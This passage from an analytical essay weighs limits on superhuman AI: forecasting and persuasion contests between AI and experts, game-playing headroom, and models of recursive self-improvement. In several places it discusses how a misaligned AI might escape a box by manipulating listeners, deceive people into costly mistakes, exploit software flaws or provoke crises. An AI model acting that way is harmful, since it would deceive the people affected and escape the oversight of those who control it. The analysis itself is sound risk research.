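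Diminishing returns can still be worth having, especially to a system competing with people who face the same uncertainty. Heylighen also cites a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. The study covered only two cases and is evidence about the models of the time. Because those models did worse than people, their results can't show how far a system could surpass people.

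His point about data is stronger, but it applies only to an isolated AI. He says acquiring new knowledge takes people, sensors, robots and laboratories working together, and that no AI could manage it alone. An AI with money or stolen access could use all of these, though it would still have to wait for the results.

### Whether people are near the limits

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that this does not show humans are near them. The biological constraints on the brain have nothing to do with how useful extra intelligence is, so there is no obvious reason for its benefits to run out at exactly our level.

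The limits can also change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory from which they could work out what to measure. Sotala suggests that an AI able to find subtler patterns might make predictions in other fields where prediction looks hopeless to people. He also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, whereas computer simulations can handle tens of thousands of variables.

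More variables do not guarantee a better forecast, however. In one of Sotala's examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less skilled experts named two of the three and couldn't build a simulation. Sotala takes this as a sign that small additions can bring large gains. It could equally mean that choosing the right variables matters more than having many.

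His reply removes a bad argument against headroom without showing that the headroom is large. That depends on the task.

### Flaws, plans, politics and molecules

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each obstacle would limit a system far more capable than people:

| Activity | Exponential search | Chaos | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
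| Planning every step in advance | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Planning and revising as events unfold | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Predicting politics a few months ahead | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Predicting politics several years ahead | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Designing molecules | Moderate | Weak | Strong |

A program that reads just 100 bytes of data has about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs, so nobody can test them all. This is a bigger problem for the defender, who wants to be sure no flaws remain, than for the attacker, who needs to find only one. An attacker with a copy of the program can also test each idea in seconds. Of these activities, finding flaws is probably the one where extra ability helps most.

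How much the obstacles to prediction limit an AI depends on the kind of plan it needs. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons. Chaos makes such a plan ridiculous, but AI Impacts adds that few people's worries depend on one. Sotala expects an AI to behave more like a good chess player, who can't work out a win from the first move but responds to each new position better than a novice. If so, the obstacles matter mainly at steps the AI cannot repeat or correct.

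Sotala cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that political forecasts are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and fall towards chance at three to five years. Rare shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 are especially hard to foresee, but it is easier to predict their consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action. An AI that caused a crisis would have an advantage because it would have to predict only the reaction.

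Designing molecules involves an enormous search, since a protein made of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Many of them may do the job well enough, so a designer needn't find the best. The harder problem is that a molecule that looks right on a computer may fail in a living body, and the only way to be sure is to make it and test it. A designer whose candidates work one time in ten, instead of one in a thousand, needs about a hundredth as many tests, but each test still takes as long as the cells or animals take to respond.

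## Whether humans already perform near the best possible in games, forecasting and persuasion

Greater ability can improve results at a task only if people fall short of the best possible performance. The mathematics of search and chaos shows that limits exist, but not how close people are to them. To test premise C, we need to measure this gap, or headroom. There is none in noughts and crosses and a lot in chess. Forecasting and persuasion matter much more to the destabilisation argument, and people disagree about how much headroom remains in them.

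### Why a perfect forecaster still makes errors

Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. The Brier score grades a forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of

$$0.7\times(1-0.7)^2 + 0.3\times(0-0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$$

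Nobody can do better on average. More generally, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. Someone who says 60% when the true probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.22, which they could lower by only 0.01. It would take about 340 questions like this one for the gap between them and a forecaster who says 70% to reach twice its standard error. Contests with 50 or 100 questions are therefore too short to reliably detect small differences in skill.

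On real questions, nobody knows the true chance of an event, and that chance depends on what the forecaster can find out. A newspaper reader might give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone who has read every local poll might give the same candidate 90%. A forecaster who reads more can therefore exceed what looked like the limit of accuracy.

### Noughts and crosses, chess and Go

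Careful adults never lose at noughts and crosses, so even a far more intelligent computer could only draw with them. It might still beat a careless child more often than they would, by setting better traps, because players who never lose can differ in how well they exploit other people's mistakes.

The draughts champion Marion Tinsley came close to perfect play, losing only seven games in a career of about 45 years. In 2007 computer scientists proved that his version of the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly.

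The best human chess players are far below the best possible level of play. IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have become much stronger since. The best are now rated around 3,600 on lists of computer players, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect just under 2% of the available points, equivalent to about one draw and 28 losses in 29 games. The exact gap is uncertain because programs earn these ratings mostly by playing each other.

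Recent programs have gained little on these lists, partly because strong programs usually draw. Suppose a perfect player met a very good program 100 times, won twice and drew the rest. The perfect player would score 51%, which the formula converts into a lead of only 7 points. The program might be making many small errors that don't cost it the game, and these would barely affect its rating.

Organisers of computer tournaments get round this by starting games from lopsided positions and having each program play both sides. In such tests, new versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, still beat old ones. The levelling-off therefore reflects draws and the rating scale at least as much as perfect play. If a position is too lopsided, however, the side with the advantage always wins, and the result again doesn't show which program is stronger. Nobody can directly measure how far programs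 are from perfect chess, because complete tables of perfect play cover only positions with seven pieces or fewer, and a game starts with 32.

Draws are very rare in Go, so they can't hide progress there. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100–0. But a system can be far better than any person and still have a weakness that an amateur can use. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a top program, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo.

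### Why games might mislead

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but attribute this mainly to speed. Chess rewards long, fast calculation, so a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on the moves it suggests. They argue that most real work needs neither fast calculation nor quick reactions. When a task does need speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and remain in charge of the rest.

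They also point out how easily a program can practise a game. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

The point about practice seems stronger than the one about speed. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that chose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. It learned from positions that Stockfish had analysed by fast calculation, so speed did help produce the skill. But the finished network judged positions very well at a glance, which people used to consider a human strength.

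Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks on which AI can leave people as far behind as it has in chess. In many others, they believe, the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They make two predictions:

- AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".
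- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' poor calibration (events they call 70% likely may not happen 70% of the time) or persuaders' limited patience.

### AI against expert forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with extra software that makes it do research before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one made by the company FutureSearch. When asked whether Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040, it read 16 websites within two minutes and put the chance at 7% after five minutes.

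On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a particular ship's passengers, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His AI beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

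That result is impressive, but not all of the best human forecasters enter the Cup. The Cup also awards points for being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, likens such results to exhibition matches.

#### Professionals as a team

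Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, in which a team of ten selected "Pro" forecasters faces a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The Pros' forecasts are hidden from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the Pros in each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
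|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. A score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.26%.

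The bots, as a team, have therefore almost caught up with the Pros. But nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported projections that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

The spring contest compared the teams on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a small real advantage. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The questions covered geopolitics, elections, Tesla's deliveries, sport and cryptocurrencies, and Metaculus doesn't give a separate score for geopolitics. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used the median of the ten Pros' forecasts as the human team's forecast, which is different from having the Pros debate the questions and revise their forecasts.

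#### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions.

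Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas experiments have shown that teams forecast better than individuals. It also argues that some of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are not what governments need to know. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to find fault, but its point about teams is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

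Another of its objections is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench can show them the current price, and forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and, after allowing for the number of tests, found that none clearly beat the price they were given. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. This could mean that market prices are near the limit of what anyone can know, but a forecaster who copied the price would also fail to beat it.

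Some AI developers have made money by betting against market prices. One of the people behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played some part. FutureSearch's portfolio had grown by 6% since June.

#### How much headroom forecasting has

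Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains ForecastBench's current scale, on which constant fifty-fifty guesses score 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, reported a leaderboard on which the superforecasters' median scored 69.3%. Better forecasting could close only part of the remaining 30.7-point gap, because even the best possible forecaster would lose an unknown number of points to irreducible error.

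People differ widely in forecasting skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the best possible performance, but this doesn't show whether superforecasters are too.

AI may also raise the limit by finding information that people miss. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents. A human specialist could do the same, but probably not for every question on the list. Forecasts from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas a forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. So even an AI no more accurate than people could forecast thousands of things that nobody would have paid people to study.

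A misaligned AI would particularly need to predict the results of its possible actions. This requires conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is still worse at these than top superforecasters. AI's record of forecasting over periods of several years is too short for a proper test.

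Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far. Bots have matched skilled people on questions about events a few months ahead, but no contest shows them meaningfully outperforming a good human team, especially on geopolitics. The similar scores could mean that both sides are close to the irreducible error. They could also mean that the bots are in the process of overtaking people, as the bots improved by almost 20 points between mid-2025 and summer 2026. The case for a limit will be much stronger if the bots stay level with the Pros for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving.

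### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from June 2026, later revised. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

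The researchers tried hard to find strong opponents for the AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

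| Human persuaders | Points by which they changed opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions changed better than the number of accurate claims did. Readers were also very poor at noticing false claims.

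The experiment with the slower AI partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. At human speed, the models were no more persuasive than the best people, as one might expect if those people were near a limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think speed is irrelevant to most tasks, whereas in these conversations speed added about four points, and people can't learn to type as fast as the models.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the same people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation would therefore be a weak way to change a country's politics, though it may be enough to influence a vote held the next day.

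#### Whether a donation goes against self-interest

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with an unrelated chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3p, about three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The comparison is also limited to typed conversations with strangers.

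This is poor evidence against the second prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity of their own accord. In the new test nobody could give more than £1, a much smaller sacrifice, and a donor may be glad to have made it. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and warn that the result might differ for larger sums or for votes. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might someone the listener already knows and trusts.

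An earlier experiment is more relevant to the prediction. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Anyone who accepted bad advice lost money.

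When the persuader was trying to mislead them, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person. Some people in both groups would have made the same mistakes alone. Claude's persuasiveness declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did well because it wrote with more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that explanation on their own conversations and found that it did not account for the AI's lead.

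This contradicts the prediction if acting against one's own interest includes being deceived into it. The quiz takers were trying to win money and were deceived about how to do it, so the experiment doesn't test a prediction that covers only people who know an action will harm them. But fraud usually works by deception, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to prefer a more honest method.

Liu and colleagues' human persuaders were also ordinary online workers, whereas the second prediction is about trained people. It therefore remains untested in its exact form, but the evidence is less favourable to it than to the forecasting prediction. AI has already beaten trained persuaders at changing opinions and collecting small gifts, and untrained ones at leading people into costly mistakes. A fair test would compare an AI with experienced fraudsters, with enough money at stake that victims would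 feel the loss, and ethics approval for it would be very hard to get.

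## Which limit would stop AI progress first

Headroom in a task matters only if AI progress continues long enough to use it. Premise B of the scaling argument is that more computation and better methods keep adding ability, and premise D is that nothing stops progress early. Both could fail long before AI approaches the limits set by physics.

### Six ceilings

Ord lists six places where an AI's ability might level off:

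- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and would still lose a hopeless game.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The best possible design still needs energy and matter. Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- **The hardware paradigm.** Silicon chips may reach their best possible design.
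- **The algorithmic paradigm.** Neural networks may reach theirs.
- **Training data.** People never write down a lot of what they know, so a very intelligent system might have no way to learn certain skills.
- **The starting system.** The first AI to take over AI research may have faults that stall progress before any of the other limits matter.

Progress stops at whichever limit it reaches first, so the enormous room for improvement that Davidson and colleagues calculate from physics doesn't help if the data run out sooner. A faulty starting system could also get stuck in the same way as evolution. For example, an AI that is good at making neural networks more efficient but bad at inventing alternatives would keep refining them.

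AI progress might also approach a ceiling with little warning. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off as an example. In it, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its maximum, although only a little over three doublings remain. A smooth upward trend is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

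### Feedback and generation time

AI companies increasingly use AI to help build better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and often describe it with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

Here *A* is the AI's ability, *k* is a constant, and *r* determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. Under this equation, each doubling of ability takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months:

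| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 41% longer | 37 years | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | Exponential |
| 1½ | 29% shorter | Just under 20 months | Infinite after 20.5 months |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 12 months | Infinite after 12 months |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out must limit ability before it reaches that point.

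Ord thinks the equation leaves out the time that feedback takes. In the equation, each tiny improvement helps with the next one immediately, but a company has to design, train and test a better model before that model can help build its successor. He calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If every loop takes at least a month, only twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. Ability can become infinite only if the loops shorten towards zero so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In that case even small gains are enough, as long as their total has no limit.

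Suppose that ability doubles with each loop, the first loop takes six months and each later loop is 10% shorter. The total time for infinitely many loops is

$$6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

so the model reaches infinity at month 60. Now suppose that no loop can be shorter than one month. The loops shrink to that length after about 50 months, and from then on ability doubles once a month.

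| Month | Doublings with no minimum | Doublings with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | 17 | 17 |
| 58 | 32 | 25 |
| 60 | Infinitely many | 27 |

Twenty-seven doublings multiply ability by 134 million, so a minimum doubling time of one month would hardly feel like a limit to anyone living through it. A three-month minimum would allow only 16 doublings by month 60, multiplying ability by about 65,000.

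Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop of AI improvement must take. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades and designing a better training process takes months, while an AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and probably run out of improvements to make if the rest stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, continue at a fast exponential rate once the loops could get no shorter, and then level off at some ceiling.

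### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) rejects the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. His central reason is that good ideas become harder to find, and replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change that. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. A billion dollars of research (after inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

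Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that large increases in computing power bring much smaller increases in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be strange to say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad then criticises the opposing arguments. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI, with the example of Alan Turing, who helped create the computer when an average person could not have. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Bostrom's model of explosive growth assumes that improvements get easier as AI gets better. He supports this by supposing that past progress took roughly constant effort, but the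 chip figures contradict that.

#### Replies

Ord's paper contains a partial answer, based on Jones's model of research. In that model the rate of progress is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *L* is the number of researchers, λ measures how well they work in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, more efficient software also means more researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The powers then add up to

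$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Progress therefore accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, even as ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.2 when β is 0.3 and 0.8 when β is 0.7. Chip research lacked this feedback because a better chip did not automatically add engineers.

Whether λ is greater than β is an empirical question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates that doubling research effort on software has generally more than doubled the software's efficiency, and puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50%. These estimates are based on the work of human researchers, who had growing amounts of computing power.

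Thorstad's evidence on performance in chess and Go is weaker than it looks because he relies on Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. This objection does not apply to his weather forecasting example, where vast increases in computing power have also brought only steady gains.

His argument is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline in research productivity builds up over many loops. He concedes that the decline may not severely threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a modestly superhuman AI requires no more than that.

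### Whether software progress needs more chips

Even with unlimited AI researchers, progress could stall for lack of chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. Adding a million researchers will achieve little if they can't make progress without more experiments, but the chip shortage matters less if careful thought can replace many of those experiments.

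Nobody has settled which is true. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to find out from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. The best test would give teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive. OpenAI has asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This suggests computing is somewhat harder to spare than colleagues, though the trade was hypothetical.

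A second dispute is about whether better methods work without bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in training have mostly benefited the largest runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

$$\text{ability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The opposing explanation is that researchers found methods suited to huge training runs because companies kept paying for huge training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit smaller ones.

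Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Under Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't yet improve limit the overall gain, so progress slows until AI can improve them too.

### The evidence of 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback was strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that this would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but the actual figure was about 9%. The 9% comes from a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025 (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, the gain would have been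 more than ninefold.

On these figures, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large. Since 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, the feedback more than doubles the effect of each original improvement but then dies out.

The estimate is very uncertain in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gain, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. But they think the effect of each point is increasing. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback can change later.

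#### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

Anthropic's warning line is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that line. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment in November. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out increased computing power as the cause.

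Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, gives a more precise figure of 1.9 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, but the range is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below it.

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

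A doubled pace also differs from an explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's test scores as following a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. If the line keeps that new slope, this is ordinary progress at a faster rate, which could still be dangerous. Ord notes that research running ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

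Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the twofold figure understates how much AI helps. AI assistance doesn't directly provide more chips or data, so the research work itself must have become much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. This argument is probably right, but it also supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, since much of the extra work doesn't turn into progress.

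#### Other measurements

Epoch's index shows no similar doubling. Its highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The two findings may be compatible, because METR studied only one company and included three internal models better than anything released. If Anthropic's speed-up is real and other companies share it, the public index should start to rise faster within a year or so.

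In OpenAI's data, the share of research tasks that agents could finish unaided rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. People still have to do whatever the agents can't, which limits how short the generation time can get.

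*2027*, by the hobby blogger therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The rating describes what the model might be able to do, so it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research became.

#### Power and chip supply

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. MacAskill estimated in 2025 that it could grow another 10,000-fold before running into power and other limits, which at the same pace would happen in roughly 2031. The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The largest training runs therefore can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, because they would eventually need every chip in the world.

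Local opposition could make the limit arrive sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, Știrile ProTV reports that METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow AI progress over the next year.

### Ranking the limits

This ranking is a judgement based on fairly thin evidence. A limit "binds" here if it noticeably slows progress, and most of these limits would do so long before they stopped it.

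| Limit | When it might bind | Confidence in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for experiments | Already, to some extent | Moderate |
| Training data, especially for work that is hard to score | Already, for some skills | Moderate |
| Power and chip supply for larger training runs | Around 2030 | Moderate |
| Minimum generation time | Once AI does most of the research | Low |
| The present kind of chip | 2030s or later | Low |
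| Neural networks as a method | Unknown | Very low |
| Faults in the starting system | Unknown | Very low |
| Energy and matter in the solar system | Long after the others | High |
| Intelligence itself | Probably last | Moderate |

Limits set by political decisions belong on a separate list because people can impose or lift them at any time. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that such limits can take effect immediately but may not last long.

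If being far better than people at a few kinds of cognitive work counts as modestly superhuman, none of these limits can keep AI below that level. The best models have probably already reached it in mathematics with checkable answers, and they would remain available if all progress stopped tomorrow.

AI is less certain to become somewhat better than the best people at most cognitive work. The most likely obstacle is a lack of training data. Experienced negotiators and hospital managers know a great deal that isn't written down, and it can take years to find out whether their decisions were good. AI could remain worse than the best people at such jobs while being far better than the best programmers at programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider such uneven acceleration more likely in the near term than rapid progress at everything.

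Power and chip supply seem less likely to stop AI below that level. By MacAskill's figures, effective compute for training could grow about ten-million-fold in the decade from 2025, even without self-reinforcing software progress. He estimates a similar increase between GPT-2, which mostly wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4, which could answer difficult questions about law and science. The next increase of that size may improve AI less, but unless the improvement is very small, AI would at least match the best people at most work that has plenty of data and clear ways to score the results.
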